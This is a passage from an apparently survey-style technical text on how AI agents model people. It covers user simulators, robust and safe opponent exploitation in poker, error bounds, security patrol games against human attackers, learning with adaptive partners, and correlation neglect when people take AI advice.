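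The realistic simulator may have helped partly because its behaviour was more varied. Varied artificial partners improved cooperation in Overcooked without any human data, and random personalities also helped in Suh's experiment. But they closed less than half the gap between the plain role-playing chatbot and the simulator trained on real messages. A fairer test would compare equally varied simulators that differ in how closely they resemble people.

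*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents a user simulator that is both realistic and deliberately difficult. It learned from human conversations and from people's own explanations of why they wrote each message. The researchers also trained it to show 13 kinds of behaviour that make users hard to help, such as changing the requirements halfway through or refusing to clarify a request. They used the simulator to train an agent for a range of interactive tasks, and trained a second agent in the same way with GPT-5.5 playing the user.

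In tests across eight task environments, the agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher than the other agent with all nine simulated users, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. Neither agent had trained with these users. A further method raised the average to 31.1. It uses the simulator's private reasoning to write advice on how the agent could have replied better, then trains the agent to make such replies without seeing the advice.

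Phan and colleagues did not report testing the trained agents with people, and some of the nine simulated users were ordinary chatbots of the kind that makes tasks too easy. The agents trained with MIMESIS can evidently cope with unfamiliar simulators, but only a study like Suh's could show whether they are also better for people.

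## Which guarantees survive when the model of the person is wrong

An agent that relies on a model of people can do badly when real people behave differently. The selfish proposer in Colored Trails, for example, lost points because people turned down greedy offers that its model predicted they would accept. In a two-player zero-sum game, a designer can calculate how much an agent risks by relying on its model and limit that risk in advance. Such limits are harder to obtain when the two sides share some interests, because the agent may need the person's help to do well.

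### The price of trusting a model

In the zero-sum game where an agent chooses U or D and a person chooses L or R, playing U 40 percent of the time guarantees the agent an average of 0.2 points a round against anyone. Suppose the agent also models the person as playing L 60 percent of the time. Under this model, U is worth 0.8 points on average and D is worth −0.2, so an agent that plays U with probability $p$ expects $0.8p-0.2(1-p)=p-0.2$. If the model is wrong and $p$ is at least 0.4, the worst case is a person who always plays R, which gives the agent an average of $1-2p$.

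| Probability of U | Average if the model is right | Average in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −1 |

Each 0.1-point increase in expected gain lowers the guarantee by 0.2 points. Suppose the agent thinks the model is right with probability $w$ and assumes the worst case otherwise. It should play U every time if $w$ is above two-thirds, and 40 percent of the time if $w$ is lower. At exactly two-thirds, every strategy in the table is equally good.

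Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, extend this calculation to large games. They change the rules so that the opponent must follow the model with probability $w$ and can otherwise play anything, then compute an equilibrium of the changed game. The agent's strategy in that equilibrium is called a "restricted Nash response". It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when $w=0$ and a best response to the model when $w=1$.

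Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with an equally good worst case earns more against the model than the agent's equilibrium strategy in the changed game. In that game, the agent's payoff is a weighted average of what it earns from the model and what it earns from the free opponent, who does as much damage as possible. Another strategy with an equally good worst case would earn at least as much from the free opponent. If it also earned more from the model, its overall payoff would be higher, and the first strategy would not be an equilibrium strategy.

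### Restricted responses in poker

Johanson's team tested the method in two-player poker with fixed bet sizes, using other poker programs as opponents. They typically watched each opponent play five million hands, recorded how often it took each action, and computed a best response to those frequencies. They also computed a restricted response, choosing $w$ so that a perfect opponent could win only about 0.1 small bets per hand from it, compared with 0.75 from a player who always folds. The 0.1 limit applied to a simplified version of poker, so the true figure could be higher.

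The table shows average winnings per hand, in thousandths of a small bet, for four of the seven modelled programs. "Others" is the average against the remaining six programs and a near-equilibrium player.

| Program modelled | Best response: program, others | Restricted response: program, others | Near-equilibrium player: program, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137, −167 | 85, 37 | 36, 59 |
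| PsOpti6 | 330, −63 | 234, 32 | 123, 46 |
| A60 | 2,170, −472 | 582, 7 | 93, 51 |
| S1399 | 118, −30 | 112, 50 | 68, 54 |

The best responses won a lot from the programs they were designed for and lost to most of the others. Every best response designed for another program lost even to A60, which was so weak that the near-equilibrium player beat it easily. The restricted responses kept much of the winnings against the programs they were designed for and still made money from the others on average. The trade-off was far better than in the U/D game because giving up a small part of the expected winnings removed most of the risk.

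Restricted responses also did better when the model was slightly wrong. S1239 and S1399 are nearly the same program. The best response to S1399 won 118 from S1399 but only 75 from S1239, while the restricted response won 112 from S1399 and 105 from S1239.

However, all seven restricted responses won less from the other programs than the near-equilibrium player did, so using one helps only if the agent has some idea of whom it is facing. Johanson and colleagues built a player that chose among four restricted responses based on its results during a 1,000-hand match. It won more than the near-equilibrium player from two competition programs that nobody had modelled, whereas a player that chose among four best responses did poorly against them. No people took part, and few would play five million hands so that an agent could model them.

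### Staking only the opponent's gifts

An agent that plays a restricted response gives up part of the minimax guarantee in the hope of winning more. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that an agent can sometimes exploit its opponent and keep the whole guarantee. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

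The agent risks only what the opponent has already given away. Suppose the person in the U/D game again has a third option, M, that always gives the agent 1 point. If the person chooses M instead of L or R, an equilibrium agent receives a gift of 0.8 points. The agent can then safely play U with 80 percent probability for one round, because its worst-case expected score of −0.6 is 0.8 below the 0.2 it is guaranteed per round. If it waits for a second gift, it has 1.6 points to spare and can play U with certainty, with a worst case of −1. Even if the person then plays R, the agent has won 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 point in three rounds, more than the 0.6 it was guaranteed.

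An equilibrium agent earns the same whether the person plays L or R, so playing L 60 percent of the time does not count as a gift. The agent therefore cannot safely exploit this habit, however long it has watched the person. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method works only in games where some of the opponent's options earn the opponent less than others against an equilibrium strategy.

The agent also has to distinguish gifts from luck. At 40 percent, it sometimes wins 2 points when the person plays L, but it more often loses 1, for an average of 0.2. If it staked its lucky wins, it would have nothing left to cover those losses. In poker, a single hand reveals only part of an opponent's strategy, so the agent assumes that the opponent would have played as damagingly as possible with every hand the agent did not see, and counts only what remains as a gift.

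Ganzfried and Sandholm tested several safe versions in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards. One risks its balance of gifts as soon as it has any, and another waits until the balance covers the possible loss from a full best response. The more aggressive versions won significantly more than an agent that only chose the most profitable equilibrium strategy. Against strong opponents who changed their play, all the safe versions did significantly better than an unprotected best response.

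These versions need an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst case of the agent's existing strategy. For instance, an agent that plays U half the time has a worst case of zero, when the person plays R. If the person plays L, the agent averages 0.5 points, all of which counts as a gift. The agent can start exploiting sooner, but its guarantee is zero instead of 0.2. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) likewise calls an agent safe if exploiting the opponent makes it no more vulnerable than before.

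*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses restricted responses in a similar way. Its agent proposes responses based on the frequencies it has observed, then calculates each one's exact worst case in the original game before deciding whether to use it. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the model of the opponent, but the calculation is possible only in games small enough to solve.

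### How far an error in the model can reach

Outside zero-sum games, a designer can still ask how much an agent loses if its model is only slightly wrong. Suppose the model's probabilities for the person's next action are off by $\delta$ in total. For example, $\delta$ is 0.1 if the model gives L a probability of 60 percent and the truth is 50. If payoffs vary by at most $R$, this error can change the estimated value of any strategy by at most $R\delta$. The agent may overrate the strategy it chooses by that much and underrate the best one by the same amount, so

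$$\text{loss}\le 2R\delta$$

In the U/D game, payoffs run from −1 to 2, so $R=3$. If the modelled probability is 60 percent and the true one is 30 percent, the bound on the agent's loss is 2 × 3 × 0.3 = 1.8 points a round. Its actual loss is 0.5, because it plays U and averages −0.1 when D would have averaged 0.4. If the true probability is 50 percent, the bound is 0.6 but the agent loses nothing, since U is still the best choice. The bound is closer to the actual loss when the modelled probability is near 40 percent, where the best choice switches between U and D. With a modelled probability of 41 percent and a true one of 31 percent, the bound is 0.6 and the loss is 0.45.

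Errors add up when each action affects what happens later. Suppose the model is off by at most $\delta$ at every step. The chance that the person has done something different from the predicted course by step $t$ is at most $t\delta$, and from then on the whole interaction may be different. The expected reward at step $t$ is therefore off by at most $Rt\delta$. Adding up $T$ steps, and doubling the result as before, gives

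$$\text{total loss}\le 2\sum_{t=1}^{T}Rt\delta=R\,\delta\,T(T+1)$$

No agent can lose more than $RT$ in total, so the bound as a share of the largest possible loss is $\delta(T+1)$.

| Steps | Limit with a 1% error | Limit with a 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 51% | 5.1% |
| 99 | 100% | 10% |
| 999 | 100% | 100% |

With a 1 percent error, the bound is uninformative after 99 steps. If the steps did not affect each other, the bound would stay at 2 percent however many there were. A real agent may do much better than the bound, because people often correct small deviations. In Overcooked, for example, a person's unexpected step to the left may only delay the soup by a second. But a designer can count on this only after showing that such errors do little harm in the task.

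The model's error must also be small in every situation that the agent, or the best alternative to it, might bring about, not only in recorded games. In the coin game, for example, the seeker's model is off by 0.7 once the hider has switched hands.

Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos (2024), in *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, prove a bound on how much worse an AI's advice becomes when it plans with an approximate model of the person it advises instead of the exact one. The person, such as a driver choosing a route, makes the final decision. The AI treats the person's interpretation of the situation, self-confidence and openness to advice as part of the hidden state in a POMDP. However, Dave and colleagues assume that the person never knows anything the AI does not, so the bound does not cover a driver who has good reason to ignore the advice because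 she can see roadworks that are missing from the traffic data.

### Planning patrols against human attackers

Outside board games, security patrols have let researchers compare guarantees with models of people. In a security game, a defender decides how often to guard each target, and an attacker who has watched the patrols chooses where to strike. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on such a game in 2007. Early programs of this kind assumed a perfectly rational attacker.

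A small example shows the danger of this assumption. One patrol guards either terminal A or terminal B. An attacker who meets the patrol loses 1 point, while a successful attack earns 2 points at A and 1 at B. The defender loses 10 points if an attack on A succeeds and 1 if an attack on B succeeds. If the patrol is at A with probability $c$, the attacker's expected payoff is $2-3c$ at A and $2c-1$ at B.

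The attacker's expected payoffs at A and B are equal at $c=0.6$. With slightly more guarding at A, a perfectly rational attacker always chooses B, and the expected damage is only about 0.6. But A is almost as attractive to the attacker, and an attack there would cause average damage of 4. A patrol plan that is optimal against a perfect reasoner therefore depends on the attacker noticing a tiny difference in payoff.

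One remedy is to plan for an attacker who makes softmax choices. In 2011 Rong Yang, Milind Tambe and colleagues tested this in an online game where people attacked one of eight gates. They found that planning for a softmax attacker protected the gates better than planning for a perfect reasoner. The US Coast Guard's patrol program for the port of Boston, introduced the same year, also assumed a softmax attacker.

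In 2012 James Pita, Tambe, Kraus and colleagues proposed a method called MATCH, which does not need to predict the attacker's mistakes. It requires that

$$\text{defender's extra loss}\;\le\;\beta\times\text{attacker's loss}$$

whenever the attacker picks something other than the best target. A mistake that costs the attacker little can then do the defender only a little harm. In the example with $\beta=1$, the condition is $10(1-c)-c\le(2c-1)-(2-3c)$, which requires $c$ to be at least 0.8125. The table compares four patrol plans by the average damage they allow.

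| Time at A | Designed for | Perfectly rational attacker | Softmax, λ = 3 | Softmax, λ = 1 | Attacker who always picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Perfectly rational attacker | 0.60 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 4.00 |
| 81.25% | MATCH, β = 1 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 1.88 |
| 91% | The worst case | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 98% | Softmax attacker, λ = 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.20 |

MATCH gives up a little against a perfect reasoner but avoids most of the damage from a careless one. It protects less than the worst-case plan against an attacker set on A, because it assumes that an attacker whose mistake badly hurts the defender will also lose by it. The plan for a very careless attacker does slightly better than the worst-case plan if its precision parameter is right, and slightly worse if the attacker is more careful than the parameter implies.

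In laboratory games, MATCH did better than the leading softmax method, even when the researchers had a significant amount of data to fit the softmax model. In 2013 Thanh Nguyen and colleagues kept softmax errors but replaced expected utility with a weighted sum of the attacker's chance of getting caught, the reward and the penalty, and fitted the weights to people's choices. In experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games, patrols planned with this model significantly outperformed MATCH. The advantage was smaller against security experts, who played more rationally than online workers.

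In the laboratory results, therefore, a guarantee is better than a poor model but worse than a good one. It is hard to know in advance whether a model is good, and real attackers provide less data than online workers. Poaching is an exception, because rangers in some parks have spent many years recording the snares and dead animals they find.

In 2017 Debarun Kar, Benjamin Ford, Tambe and colleagues used such records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda to compare 41 models. A combination of decision trees predicted attacks better than behavioural models related to softmax choice. A decision tree makes its prediction from the answers to a series of questions about a place, such as how far it is from a road or how often rangers have visited it. It does not assume that poachers weigh rewards against risks. In a month-long test, rangers who followed the trees' predictions found a poached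 elephant and more than a dozen snares, including a roll of elephant snares not yet set.

Better predictions of where poachers go under existing patrols do not automatically lead to better patrols. If rangers concentrate on the predicted places, poachers may move, and a decision tree trained on past patrols may not predict where. Softmax models can predict how poachers will respond to patrols that nobody has tried, though the predictions may be wrong. Rangers' records also leave out snares they missed and places they never visited, so an area that looks safe in the data may never have been searched.

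### Partners who adapt

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that no method can reliably learn how a partner behaves if the partner may adapt in any way. This matters in cooperation because an agent usually can't fall back on a strategy that works with everyone, and might otherwise learn how each partner behaves.

In one example, Alice and Bob each choose red or blue in every round. They earn 2 points if they match and 0 otherwise, but Bob can also play safe, which earns 1 point whatever Alice does. One possible Bob plays red until Alice first chooses blue, and then plays safe forever. Another does the same with the colours reversed. Alice has to choose before she knows which Bob she has met, and if she chooses wrong, they earn 1 point instead of 2 in every later round. Her best strategy for handling both Bobs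 is to pick a colour at random and keep to it, which averages 1.5 points a round in the long run.

Few people would punish a single mistake for ever, so Loftin and Oliehoek then consider only forgiving partners. With a forgiving partner, Alice can commit to one action at any point and get the same long-run average payoff as if she had chosen it from the start. Existing learning methods can find the best action if there is also a fixed trial period after which her average payoff is close to its long-run value. But if the partner is learning, the trial she needs may get longer the more they have played. For example, if Bob responds to whichever colour Alice has chosen most often, and she has played red 100 times, she has to play blue 101 times before he switches.

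Without a fixed trial period, a partner can defeat any learning method. Suppose there are ten actions, and Alice earns 1 point for matching Bob and 0 otherwise. If her method settles on one action, Bob can act at random until she has almost certainly settled, then match her only on an action she was unlikely to settle on. She averages at most about 0.2 points, although that action would have earned her 1.

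If her method never stops experimenting, Bob can predict when she will probably try something else and act at random until just after that point. Had she kept going, he would have begun to match her. She gives up too early every time and averages about 0.1. For a method that sometimes settles and sometimes keeps experimenting, Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two tricks. With $N$ actions, some forgiving partner makes Alice fall short of the best action by at least

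$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right)^2$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. This is about 0.32 for ten actions and approaches 0.5 as the number grows.

Bob needs to know Alice's method in detail to play these tricks, and for some methods no computer program could carry them out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable method could succeed with every computable, forgiving partner. However, most published learning methods either settle or keep experimenting, and a program can play Bob's part against both kinds. The theorem means that any guarantee of cooperation has to assume something about how the partner adapts, but it does not imply that people are impossible to work with.

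Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that Bob adapts for a reason. He might choose the simplest strategy that does well given what he believes about Alice, so he would not prepare elaborate punishments for things he never expects her to do. Or he might reason to a limited depth, as in the cognitive hierarchy, where the lowest-level players never adapt. Loftin and Oliehoek did not yet have a learning method with a guarantee under either assumption.

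In 2023 Loftin, Mustafa Mert Çelikok and Oliehoek proposed a more general definition of a rational partner, based on regret, the measure that piKL keeps small. Over its lifetime, a rational partner does almost as well as it could have done with the best alternative strategy. One way to measure this is to compare Bob's results with those of a single fixed action. This rules out his trick when Alice settles on one action, because he earns 0.1 points a round by continuing to act at random, when copying her would have earned him 1. The proposal also requires such partners to cooperate well with each other, so that neither could do better without the other doing worse.

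Even with these requirements, a newcomer does not know which convention the partners use, such as keeping left or right in a corridor. Loftin, Saptarashmi Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok proved in 2024 that the two requirements are not enough to ensure cooperation with a stranger from a group that has its own conventions. An agent can instead learn by watching members of the group interact with one another. The researchers found that it may need far fewer observations than it would need to imitate them, because it can rely on the partners to adapt sensibly.

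### When good advice does harm

When an AI only gives advice, an ideal reasoner can never expect to do worse with the extra information, because they can ignore it if it is useless. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that this guarantee can fail for people who do not notice that the AI's information overlaps with their own.

Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease. A doctor detects 70 percent of cases and wrongly suspects the disease in 1 percent of healthy people, and an AI is equally accurate. If the doctor alone suspects the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5 percent. If the AI agrees based on independent evidence, the probability rises to 83 percent. But if the AI has looked at the same X-ray and always makes the same mistakes as the doctor, the probability stays at 6.5 percent. A doctor who treats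 the AI's agreement as independent evidence will then be far too confident, a mistake psychologists and economists call correlation neglect.

Amin and colleagues prove that, for common measures of error,

$$\text{gain from advice}=\text{value of the AI's new information}-\text{penalty for misusing it}$$

For an ideal reasoner the penalty is zero, so advice never hurts. To work out the penalty for correlation neglect, they assume that a person and an AI each estimate an unknown number from several clues. The overlap $\omega$ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If $\tau_0$, $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ measure how precise the initial knowledge, the person's clues and the AI's clues are, a person who ignores the overlap has an expected squared error of

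$$\frac{1}{S}+\frac{2\omega\tau_A}{S^2},\qquad S=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$$

Without the AI, the person's error is $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$. The table gives the errors for an overlap of 70 percent, with $\tau_0$ and $\tau_H$ both equal to 1.

| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Ideal reasoner with AI | Person who ignores the overlap, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.489 | 0.514 |
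| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.459 | 0.489 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.464 |

The weak AI helps the ideal reasoner slightly but harms the person who ignores the overlap. An AI as precise as the person helps both. The strongest AI in the table also helps the person who ignores the overlap, but that person would do better to let the AI decide alone. In this model, advice can do harm only if the person already knows more than half of the AI's clues and the AI's precision is below $(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\omega-1)$, which is 0.8 here. In this example, when the overlap is above 75 percent, the person and the AI together do not beat the better of the two alone at any level of precision.

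These results are mathematical, but Amin and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse. They recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap, and designing interfaces that separate new evidence from old. Both remedies require knowing what each person has already taken into account. The thresholds also depend on people weighing the AI's precision correctly and making no mistake except ignoring the overlap. A doctor who distrusts all computers would gain less from independent evidence than the model predicts.
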